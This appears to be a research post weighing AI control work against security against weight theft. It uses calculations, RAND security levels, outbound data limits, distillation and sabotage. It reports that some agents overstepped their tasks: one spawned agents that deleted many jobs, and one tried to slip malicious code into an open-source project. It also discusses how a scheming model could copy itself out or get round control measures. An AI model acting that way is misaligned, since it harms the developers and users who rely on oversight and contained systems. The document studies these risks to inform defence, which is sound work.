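| A thief won't apply control | A thief needs it to get useful work from a model that schemes | The thief recognises the problem and accepts the cost |
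| Theft leads to significant harm | Delaying the stolen model's escape is valuable | Somebody uses the delay well |
| Developers can't stop top state attackers | AI labour could greatly improve security | The improvement arrives before the theft |

The reply about honest work is the most persuasive. Ryan imagined an extreme case in which a misaligned model is freely available for download. The developer could no longer prevent the model's escape, but would still want its own copies to do security or safety research without sabotaging the results. It would need that help more than before, because it would have to repair its defences and prepare for whatever the other copies might do, and a scheming model would be especially dangerous in that job.

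He was also worried about a model running unmonitored inside the company with full permission to act there. This would be dangerous even if another copy were already outside the company's control, because the company probably has much more computing power than most thieves and is where the next model will be trained. Ladish observed that stealing GPT-4's weights would have given someone some help in building a successor, but they would still have needed OpenAI's source code and engineering talent. A thief's copy therefore falls behind unless the thief can improve it or steal again, while a misaligned model inside the developer might be able to influence its successors.

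The reply that thieves will want control too is weaker, though in response to it Braun said he had probably underestimated how much control it takes to get useful work out of a model that is able and inclined to scheme. Ideally, the need for control would lead a thief to contain the model, or make the model less attractive to steal, but he didn't want to rely much on that. Ryan agreed that some actors might not see that control was in their interest. Another commenter expected thieves to steal the safety methods along with the model, and suggested that developers publish the methods and explain why they use them. That seems an easy precaution for general methods, but publishing the details of a company's own defences could help an attacker or a scheming model get around them.

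Ryan thought that control could sometimes serve its purpose before the theft mattered. If control reduced a model's usefulness only slightly and AI progress were fairly slow, the developer could get the most important research done before its adversaries trained much more powerful models. In a fast race, a developer whose weights have been stolen may be unable to accept control that halves a model's usefulness, because the thief can use the model without that loss. Ryan accepted this, and wrote that without sufficient security it is difficult to adopt any sizable safety measure, including slowing down, unless there is substantial coordination or much more aggressive action by the US government.

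Theft can therefore weaken control at the developer as well as in the thief's data centre. A ten-person team that uses 3% of the company's computing power and doesn't slow anyone down is less exposed to this than a team whose measures require the company to accept delays, because managers would save little by cutting the small team's work after a theft.

Braun also objected that control may encourage companies to build a dangerous model by making it seem manageable. Ryan replied that other safety strategies have the same drawback. Theft makes it worse, because a company might build a model only because it trusts its control measures, and then have the model stolen by someone who has none. In that case the world would have been better off without the control work. This concern is serious if the developer is cautious and would otherwise wait, but a rushed developer would build the model anyway.

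### If China stole the model

Ryan gave an example of how control could still help after a theft. In his example, China steals the model and uses it heavily. The American developer wants to keep using its own copies without causing huge problems. It worries less about their escape, though it would still rather not let the model spread further. It coordinates with China, and both sides slow down and take enough precautions to keep the model from escaping either of them. This makes control practical for a while, and the developer uses the time to put huge amounts of AI labour into finding a more robust approach to alignment that takes fewer resources, or into building the case for stronger coordination.

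In this scenario, the Chinese side needs to be good at only one part of control, preventing the model from escaping, and even delaying an escape would help. But the scenario still depends on several strong assumptions.

- The Americans know about the theft. Ladish thinks victims never detect most attacks by states, because most of the targets in leaked US intelligence records have never appeared in public reports. Banerjee expects a state to keep quiet about a stolen model, partly because admitting to the theft would be diplomatically costly.
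- Few others have the model. An agreement between two countries does little if a third has a copy, or if thieves steal it again from the Chinese data centres.
- Both governments believe the model might be dangerous to its owner. A scheming model would try not to provide the evidence.
- Each side can check that the other has slowed down, or trusts it enough not to need to.
- The developer's American competitors slow down as well. No company can arrange that alone, so the US government has to take part.
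- The AI labour produces real alignment research. For that, the developer's control measures have to work.

Each of these could fail, and several depend on politics that a safety team can't influence. The agreement is slightly easier to imagine if both sides have the same model, because they are then roughly level and neither has to give up a large lead by slowing down. But a country that has just caught up by stealing a model may feel that it is about to win.

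Ryan offered the scenario as an example and did not say how likely it was. One coherent scenario is enough to refute the claim that control can never help after a theft, but showing that control usually helps would take many such scenarios or a few likely ones.

### Worse, mostly wasted or entirely wasted?

People who discuss the theft objection may mean that theft makes the situation worse, that it cancels most of the benefit of other safety work, or that it cancels all of it. A small calculation helps to distinguish these three claims.

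Suppose the model is scheming. Without control, the developer's own copies cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, and control lowers this to *p′*. A state steals the model in time to matter with probability *t*, and if it does, the stolen copy causes a catastrophe with probability *q*. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding both is (1 − *p*)(1 − *tq*) without control and (1 − *p′*)(1 − *tq*) with it. The benefit of control is the difference, (*p* − *p′*)(1 − *tq*). If theft were impossible, the benefit would be *p* − *p′*, so the possibility of theft multiplies the benefit by 1 − *tq*.

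One could use Redwood Research's 80% for *t*. That favors the theft objection, because 80% is the chance that governments try to steal the weights, not that they succeed.

| Chance that a stolen copy causes a catastrophe (*q*) | Share of control's benefit that remains if *t* = 80% |
|---|---|
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 100% | 20% |

Theft cancels all the benefit only if both the theft and the resulting catastrophe are certain, and none of the arguments comes close to showing that. To cancel more than half, *q* has to be above 62.5%. That is hard to justify for a single careful state, but more plausible if the model spreads. If three careless groups each had an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 66%. This fits Ryan's remark that the situation is much worse if a powerful AI is stolen, especially by several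 actors, but "isn't obviously fatal".

The calculation leaves out several things. Honest work from the developer's models might lower *q*, for example by producing better defences or evidence that persuades the thief to be careful, which would make control worth more than the table suggests. Competition after the theft might force the developer to drop some of its control measures, which would make control worth less. The two dangers are also not really independent, because the copies share the same weights and might cooperate. Finally, *q* should be estimated for a stolen model that is scheming, held by someone who may not suspect this, and that value is higher than the one for an ordinary stolen model.

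The evidence supports the claim that theft makes things worse, and nobody in Braun's thread disputed it. Theft plausibly cancels most of the benefit of other safety work if several careless actors get the model, or if the model is so capable that a single mistake is fatal, but this has not been established in general.

The answer also depends on the kind of safety work. Filters that stop members of the public from getting help with biological weapons keep most of their value if a state steals the model and keeps it secret, because a would-be terrorist still can't get a copy, but they lose nearly all of that value if the thief publishes the weights. Control remains useful within the developer in both cases, for as long as the developer can sustain it.

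### More important but harder to improve

Ryan's objections matter less for setting priorities than his concession that security is a huge factor in how AI turns out, "plausibly more important than technical safety work done in advance". He thought that safety researchers probably underestimate it, but also that a given amount of effort probably achieves notably less on security.

Ladish seems to say the opposite in his talk, where he called security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because, unlike alignment, it requires no fundamental scientific discoveries. But he was describing what a country could do. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, and he thought it was really unlikely to happen without heavy government involvement. A problem can be tractable for a government and a large company but nearly intractable for ten researchers. The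 theft objection and the affordability argument could both be right, because the first is mostly about how important security is and the second is mostly about what a small team can do about it.

When a commenter asked Braun why he didn't work on security himself, he answered that he was excited about his interpretability project, thought he had a positive influence on his team, and hadn't worked out what the best security projects would be. He planned to spend more time on that question. His tentative list included reports like RAND's, forecasts of how long companies would need to reach a given level of security, and demonstrations to convince national security officials that AI will become a top-priority target. A few people could do any of these without authority over a data centre. His last idea was to improve security at an AI company directly, which he thought would probably mean becoming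 a full-time employee. The ten people in Shlegeris's scenario already work at an AI company, though not in its security department.

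## What would a state gain by stealing the model?

Foreign governments can already use many leading American models, even where the companies forbid it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses.

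Using a model on a company's servers can expose the user's work to that company. In one case, a user loaded surveillance footage of one person into what looked like Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests to Claude, so Anthropic saw the footage. Anthropic thinks the user was probably linked to the Chinese military. A government with its own copy of the weights could do such work in private.

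### What the weights provide

A state could remove a stolen model's refusals with a little extra training and immediately use it for hacking, intelligence analysis or weapons research. It could also use the model to develop its own next model, by training the stolen one further or by having it write and grade training material. With the weights, the state could see all the reasoning the model produces before it answers, which developers try to hide partly because rivals can train on it.

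Theft may also be the only way to get a model that its developer has not released. The general public has no access to Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy either one by training another model on its answers.

A state that steals the model must still supply the computing power to run it. Suppose the developer has enough chips to run 100,000 copies and the thief has a fifth as many chips. The thief could then run about 20,000 copies, or fewer if its chips are older or its software is worse. That may be enough for hacking or weapons design, because the harm those copies do depends little on how many the developer is running. In a research race, how many copies the thief runs relative to the developer matters much more. The thief would also need some of its chips for the experiments that the copies propose.

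One fifth is a realistic ratio of Chinese to US spending. Chan said in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba's planned yearly average is about 22% of Microsoft's figure. Smaller Chinese developers are much further behind. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A government could pool several companies' chips for a stolen model, but that would take them away from other projects.

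Nor does the thief get later versions of the model, or the staff and methods behind the original.

### How theft shortens a lead

Stein-Perlman thinks AI that helps a company as much as making its employees ten times faster would make overall progress only about three times faster, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour. But he argues that if rivals could steal this AI immediately, the developer could not give safety much priority without losing the race.

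For example, suppose a developer is six months ahead of a state's best project, and its new model lets it progress at three times the ordinary speed while the state progresses at the ordinary speed. The factor of three is Stein-Perlman's, and the other numbers are invented. If the developer stopped improving its models and worked only on safety, the state would need six months to catch up.

If the state steals the model, the developer loses its six-month lead and will fall behind as soon as it stops. But the state has fewer chips, so the stolen model might raise its speed to only one and a half times the ordinary speed. The developer could match that while putting half its effort into safety. If the theft raised the state's speed to two and a half times the ordinary speed, the developer could put only a sixth of its effort into safety without falling behind.

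The example is too simple, since halving the effort rarely halves the speed exactly, but it suggests that Stein-Perlman's conclusion depends on how much computing power the thief has. Theft removes the developer's head start, but a developer with more chips than the thief still has some room for safety work, though managers who fear losing may not use it. A developer that doesn't know about the theft may pause, believing it still has a six-month lead.

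Theft by a state also matters less if the developer has little lead over its domestic competitors. A company whose American competitors are a month behind can spend about a month on extra safety work before they catch up, whether or not China has its weights. Keeping China six months behind would give the company more time for safety only if a law or an agreement also slowed its American competitors.

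### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a made-up American developer, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. Stealing OpenBrain's Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, but Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance, so they consider waiting for a better model.

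They wait until February 2027 and take Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. With help from an insider's account, the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI system monitoring network traffic detects the theft. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

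China's gain starts shrinking almost immediately because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day. By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain build Agent-3, while DeepCent has been scrambling to run the stolen model efficiently. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies regularly obtain American research secrets, but Russia has little use for them because it has no major AI project.

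In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the leading American companies to protect their weights at about SL2 until 2026 and to reach SL3 during that year. He expected the move from SL3 to SL5 to take about 12 months, with the government treating it as a top priority. Some of the forecast's security assumptions came partly from anonymous polls of security professionals.

The forecast for SL3 looks good so far. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, according to a summary of the newspaper's 4 December story in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The scenario's pace of research also looks about right. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI can double the speed of the company's algorithmic progress by January 2027. Anthropic said in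 November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.

The scenario's predictions about China have held up less well. *AI 2027* has Beijing start to merge the country's AI companies in mid-2026. That summer, Anthropic still traced attempts to copy Claude back to several competing Chinese companies, though the scenario allows a year for the merger to finish. The scenario doesn't have China steal model weights until February 2027, and there seems to be no public report so far of a state stealing a leading developer's weights.

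### Catching up without the weights

A state could instead steal research ideas. Dean assumed that a thief could get valuable ideas by taking about 1 kilobyte of text a month, while stealing a model would mean taking about 2 terabytes. He called this a difference of around a million times, but by his figures it is about two billion. He estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to such ideas, and he thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might get some of them.

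Stolen ideas take longer to use than stolen weights. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months for a training run, while the rival kept improving its own models. Companies and researchers also copy methods without espionage. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

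The best-documented method is distillation, training a model on a rival model's answers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It linked over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. These figures don't show how much the exchanges improved the companies' models.

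CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation also saves computing power. The American company's chips generate the training data, which leaves the Chinese developer's scarce chips free for other work. Other Chinese developers can then distil the new model.

Distillation has limits too. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer match a broad range of capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Learning from a rival's answers also doesn't replace the trial-and-error training that current models need. Companies can also withhold their best models from would-be copiers, or make copying less useful. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking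 skills from its Fable model after safeguards degraded the results, and switched to models it considered less protected.

Chinese developers also make progress of their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that they innovate close to the frontier despite having much less computing power, partly because they publish their models for others to build on. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes most of their progress to copying. It argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025 because each new release follows a round of distillation, and that the American lead might otherwise be far larger than seven months.

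Distillation probably helps Chinese companies a good deal, but nobody has shown that it explains most of their progress. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in capabilities has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has too.

### How much does theft add if the gap is only months?

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so the performance of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how far behind those companies are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, finds that open models are further behind on tests whose questions are private. That may be because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on published questions.

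| Source | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Individual models can make a more dramatic impression. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, impressed Silicon Valley in June by matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own.

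Any government can download these open models without stealing anything, and some are already dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A state that steals the best released American model gains roughly four to ten months of progress over the open models. That is a real advantage, but open models would catch up with the stolen copy within a year if the gap stayed the same and the thief did not improve it.

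The gain could be much larger if the state stole an unreleased model. The table's estimates cover models that outsiders could test, but developers may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it. If open models trail the best released model by six months, and the developer has already used its newest model internally for three months, stealing the newest model would gain the state nine months.

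A lead of a few months also matters more when AI speeds up research. At Stein-Perlman's threefold speed, a developer makes 18 months of ordinary progress in six, so a rival that gets the same model six months late could be facing a far more capable successor. Security therefore still matters in the period when AI does much of the research, even if the gap in calendar time is small. A small gap gives more reason to expect little from protecting the weights of a model that the company is about to sell to the public, since rivals can copy much of it from its answers.

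### Are states actually trying?

The most direct government statement is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US signals intelligence, infrastructure security and federal law enforcement agencies. It accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That phrase means the government probably knew about the copying, not that it directed it, and the advisory does not concern theft of weights.

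The advisory also gives outsiders little evidence they can check, and at least one of its details is hard to believe. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

The companies' own reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic is highly confident about who ran the campaigns it describes and gives many specifics, but it competes with the companies it accuses. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of another campaign but offered no hard evidence. Still, the accusations broadly agree, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong.

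There is good evidence that state hackers steal valuable software from companies. Anthropic's September report describes a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to run much of its operation, in which it stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. The targets Anthropic describes were mainly governments, diplomats, think tanks and the defence industry, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and did not include an AI developer's weights.

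Public court cases are not much more helpful. The files in the Linwei Ding case, for example, contained no weights. Dean's security professionals largely agreed on a forecast that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the relevant employees were already leaking secrets, based on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project, but he offered no direct evidence about AI companies.

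The public case that states are trying to steal weights therefore rests mainly on their motives, their record against other targets and the companies' weak defences. These are good reasons to expect attempts, but they are much less useful for estimating how many have happened or how close any came to succeeding. Intelligence agencies that know more have reasons to keep it secret.

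## Is security worth having if a top state could still get through?

No frontier developer can currently keep out a state that attacks it with new combinations of unknown software flaws. Anthropic admitted this about itself and its competitors in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security content of Anthropic's report. If protection against states were all or nothing, a company that could not reach SL5 might as well not defend against states at all.

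But security is a matter of degree. A company can lower *t*, the chance that a state steals the model in time to matter, without bringing it to zero. The benefit of control depends on *t* in the calculation used to test the theft objection. If a stolen copy has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting *t* from 80% to 60% raises the share of control's benefit that survives from 60% to 70%.

### Fewer thieves and later thefts

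If a company reached SL4, fewer governments could steal its model weights. Many intelligence agencies can carry out the standard operations that RAND designed SL4 to stop, but only the most capable states can carry out the top-priority operations that might still get through.

Braun, who made the theft objection, thinks this matters even if the best attackers still get in. The governments with the most capable hackers don't want terrorists to have the model either. A government that stole it would probably want to use it alone and, he hopes, would guard it against its own adversaries. It might share the model with allies, but the model would at least spread more slowly. He concludes that having fewer possible thieves is good for anyone who thinks the number of parties with the model might matter.

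Reducing the number of thieves can lower the risk a lot. Suppose each thief independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with the model or losing it to someone who does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 57% with eight thieves and 19% with two. These numbers are invented, and the 10% may be too low even for a careful state. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2017, WikiLeaks said it had obtained a trove of the CIA's hacking tools.

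Delaying a theft also reduces what the thief gains. Openly published models trail the best released American ones by roughly four to ten months. If open models would match a new model after eight months, a company that delays its theft by four months halves the time that the stolen copy gives a state an advantage.

Better defences also force a state to use more of its limited resources on a theft. A state can run only a handful of top-priority operations, and each one risks exposing its tools. If it exploits an unknown flaw in widely used software, the victim may discover the flaw, and the state can then no longer rely on it elsewhere.

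A longer or more elaborate operation gives the company more chances to notice. Even if it notices too late to stop the theft, it can warn its government and stop counting on a lead it no longer has. But RAND reports that advanced attackers usually stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never heard about the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of.

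None of this protects a company that a top state has made its main target. A safety plan that relies on SL4 should therefore assume that a leading state will get the weights if it tries hard enough. The model most likely to attract that much effort is one that can automate AI research, which is also the model most worth protecting. Partial security probably helps most before a company has such a model. After that, it still helps protect against weaker states and non-state attackers.

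A company also has to keep improving just to stay at the same level. The commentary on Anthropic's report lists three reasons the company gives for expecting security to get harder:

- The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose own security varies.
- Models improve faster than defences do, so attackers become more capable.
- The company is closing the other ways to get at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder. This makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

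Braun gives another reason to start before SL5 is affordable. He expects that if AI became powerful enough, the US government might start its own project or partner with a single company. A company that already had much of the infrastructure for tight security would be a more convincing partner. This is speculative, but it means that unfinished security work might still be useful if the government completed it.

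### Measures that work against several dangers

RAND listed 38 methods an attacker could use to steal weights and judged only eight of them feasible for states but not for lesser attackers. A count of methods is a crude measure, because the eight may be the hardest and most expensive to stop. Still, a company that defends itself against criminals also closes off many of the routes a state would try first.

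Some measures help against a misaligned model as well.

| Measure | Spies and criminals | Insiders | A misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Copying the weights takes longer | Copying the weights takes longer | Copying itself out takes longer |
| Fewer people and programs with access to the weights | Fewer accounts to take over | Fewer people able to steal | Fewer programs to act through |
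| Approval by two people | One hijacked account is not enough | One disloyal employee is not enough | One careless approval is not enough |
| Better records of activity | Staff can find intrusions | Staff can find theft and misuse | Staff can find actions nobody asked for |

RAND expects the measures against insiders in the second row to reduce the risk from outsiders too, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account has that employee's access.

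Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's two-person approval process for access to model weights. An employee has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's agreement at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. The company also allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. These were among more than 100 new controls, introduced at a time when just 5.2% of employees worked in security or closely related roles.

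The commentary describes two incidents that show what happens without good records. In one, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not recording that employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents, and Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted many jobs. The company believes the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't check.

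In the other incident, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on its models through outside vendors. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic took eleven months to notice the gap, and better records might have revealed it much sooner. The company later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

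Anthropic wants to use its planned central records to detect attacks from outside and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". A security team and a control team could both use such a system, so they could argue for it together. Keeping records also has drawbacks. Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because it has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Some customers had chosen the service on the condition that it kept none of their data.

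### Limits on outbound data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in February 2024 for limiting how much data can be uploaded from where the weights are stored. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under such a limit, even after breaking into everything else. Redwood considered preventing exfiltration crucial against both misuse and misalignment.

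Anthropic announced its first limits on outbound data in May 2025, calling them preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. Security systems can block the traffic if an unusual amount of data starts to leave. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits also forced its staff to find out what data was leaving and why, which made them better at detecting attacks in general.

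A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes per second, so it could transfer out a whole 2-terabyte model (2 million megabytes) in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabyte per second, the transfer would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

| Limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if a tenth of the data is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
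| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2.3 days |

The last column uses RAND's cautious assumption that a compressed copy might be a tenth of the size. The limit only gives the company time to detect and stop the theft. Even 23 days would help little if nobody is watching for the theft, though a company that monitors for it may need no more than 2.3.

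A company can't set the limit below the amount of data its customers need. Rinberg (2026) estimates very roughly in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, or about 12 megabytes per second. A limit at that rate would delay the theft of a 1-terabyte model by only about a day. A commenter estimated 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day per data centre and 1 to 10 terabytes for a model, which leaves the ratio about the same. Another reader pointed out that a thief who used the entire connection for a day would block every customer, and someone would surely notice. In practice, the delay depends on how much spare capacity the company leaves above its normal traffic.

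Rinberg and his co-authors looked for ways to shrink the normal traffic. Text compresses much better than weights do, especially if a language model does the compressing. They compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size without losing any information. A company sending out a terabyte a day could then limit outgoing traffic to about 1.2 megabytes per second, which would lengthen the one-day delay to about ten days. Having the model rewrite its answers more briefly would roughly double the delay again, judging by tests on mathematics and coding problems. A more extreme method might extend it to 250 days, but it works on only some questions and is not ready for use.

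Outsiders can't tell how low Anthropic's outbound limits are now. The company lists them among ten notable controls in its August report, but it removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, even without outbound limits, the company could probably keep out the attackers its standard covers, if the standard leaves out sophisticated insiders. If he is right, the limits matter most against the attackers the standard leaves out, which are states and employees with access to the weights.

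An outbound limit doesn't stop attackers who don't need the weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never accessed the weights.

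Distillation also requires far less data than stealing the weights. Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attempt, provided the copied model improves. At 100 kilobytes each, they would all pass through a 1-megabyte-per-second limit in under 17 minutes. Research ideas take up even less data. A limit also doesn't prevent harm that an employee or a misaligned model causes inside the company.

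The limit also protects only the copies behind it. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's security can be no better than that of the companies whose data centres hold its weights. RAND likewise says that if one spare copy is poorly guarded, excellent protection for the others doesn't help.

### Where the aims conflict

RAND assigned each defence to the security level matching the least capable attackers who could carry out the attack it prevents. Much of what SL5 adds, such as bodyguards for executives and searches for tampered cables, therefore does little against anyone except a leading state. Isolated networks are an exception, because they also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out or attack other organisations. A team worried mainly about misalignment has good reason to support isolation and much less reason to use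 up its influence arguing for bodyguards.

Some defences against states may make a company more vulnerable to ordinary hackers. SL5 pushes a company towards writing its own software, but Braun points out that people find fewer of the flaws in a new internal tool than in a popular one, because far fewer people use it. The company might also have to hire many engineers to write the replacements, and any of them could insert a flaw deliberately. For companies at SL1, RAND instead recommends relying on existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix old ones. AI that is good at finding flaws should help, but Braun expects the popular tools to keep their advantage for at least a couple of years.

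Security conflicts most directly with safety work over access to the newest models. If a company cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, as some of RAND's experts wanted, a ten-person safety team would make up a large share of them, and a security officer could reasonably ask why the team needs that access.

RAND thinks companies can reduce this conflict considerably by having people work with the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult. This would suit researchers who test how a model behaves, since they need its answers and perhaps permission to train it in certain ways. It would suit interpretability researchers less well, because they need to examine the model's internals. A safety team could usefully help design the software, since it knows which experiments the software has to allow.

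Money and staff are limited too. When Anthropic postponed its "moonshot" projects in May, it put ordinary improvements that help against almost all attackers ahead of preparing for the world's best-resourced ones. This order fits RAND's general advice that companies get one security level working well before paying for the next. But RAND advises companies that must climb several levels within a few years to start early on whatever takes longest.

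### Sabotage without theft

Even perfect protection against theft of the weights would not stop an attacker from corrupting the model in place. Braun argues that such sabotage could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and would be much easier than theft once a company has reasonable security.

He argues that a company can restrict what leaves an isolated network, because the results of most experiments are small, but can restrict what enters much less, because training a model takes large amounts of outside data. Rinberg found a similar imbalance in everyday use. He estimated from about 20 of his peers in AI safety that a team's use of models and agents produces 5 gigabytes of output a week and takes in about 20 times as much. Tighter limits on outbound data would not restrict this larger inbound flow.

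Braun then considers two cases. If the model is scheming, the company depends on control to contain it, and an attacker only has to weaken the control measures, because the model would already be a powerful insider with its own reasons to cause trouble. If the model is aligned, the company will probably have fewer controls around it, so an attacker who made it misaligned would face less resistance afterwards. Braun thinks this second case may be harder to defend. He expects that a capable attacker could undo the alignment of one running copy much more easily than steal the weights, because simple tricks still get models to ignore their training.

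He doesn't estimate how much easier sabotage would be, and the evidence is mixed. Agents can already attempt attacks on the software that companies depend on. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, one tried to slip hidden malicious code into an open-source project, though it had picked the wrong target. On the other hand, Anthropic argues that criminals would already be hijacking its agents on a large scale for free computing power if they could do so reliably, and nobody seems to have managed this. That is some reassurance about common criminals, but less about a state, which would need to succeed only once and would keep its method secret.

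States may also have less reason to sabotage a model than to steal it, as Braun accepts. A stolen model is useful to the thief, whereas a catastrophe might hurt the saboteur too. But a government could sabotage a rival's model just to slow the rival down, and misjudge the consequences. States have sabotaged strategic technology before. The Stuxnet software, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

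Sabotage is easier to recover from than theft, an important difference that Braun doesn't discuss. A company can shut down a corrupted model or go back to an earlier version, but it can't recall stolen weights. This helps only if the company finds the damage before it has used the corrupted model to train a successor or write its security software. Good records and trustworthy backups therefore help more against sabotage than against theft.

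A team that guards only the weights could meet its goal and still miss the attack that matters. A team that works only on control still has to consider states, because a state might attack its tools. Protecting those tools is a much smaller job than reaching SL5. It mostly means knowing who can change them, having a second person review each change and checking that the version in use is the one the team approved. Anthropic already applies similar rules to its most sensitive code, requiring extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a named team responsible for each critical part.

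The second of Anthropic's moonshot projects is also about sabotage. The company built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so staff could tell if someone had swapped or altered the model. While developing it, the company began signing all text its models produce internally. By October, this had caught one very rare, harmless glitch. The system can evidently detect small accidental errors, but nobody has reported how it performs against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

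## How should a small team divide its effort?

A team that spends a month on control can't spend that month on security. A short calculation with invented figures shows which quantities matter most when choosing between them.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the team puts all its effort either into control or into preventing a state from stealing the weights. Five quantities decide which is better:

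- *c* is how much the team's control work would cut the risk of catastrophe if no theft occurred.
- *t* is the chance that a state steals the model in time to matter.
- *k* is the share of control's benefit that a theft destroys.
- *H* is how much a theft itself adds to the risk of catastrophe.
- *d* is how much the team's security work would lower *t*.

Control is then worth *c*(1 − *tk*) and security is worth *dH*, so the team should prefer security if it can lower the chance of theft by more than *c*(1 − *tk*)/*H*.

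This version ignores the fact that preventing a theft also protects everyone else's control work. If all that work would cut the risk by *C*, security is worth *d*(*H* + *kC*). The table assumes that *c* is 2 percentage points and *H* is 10. The last column also assumes that *C* is 10.

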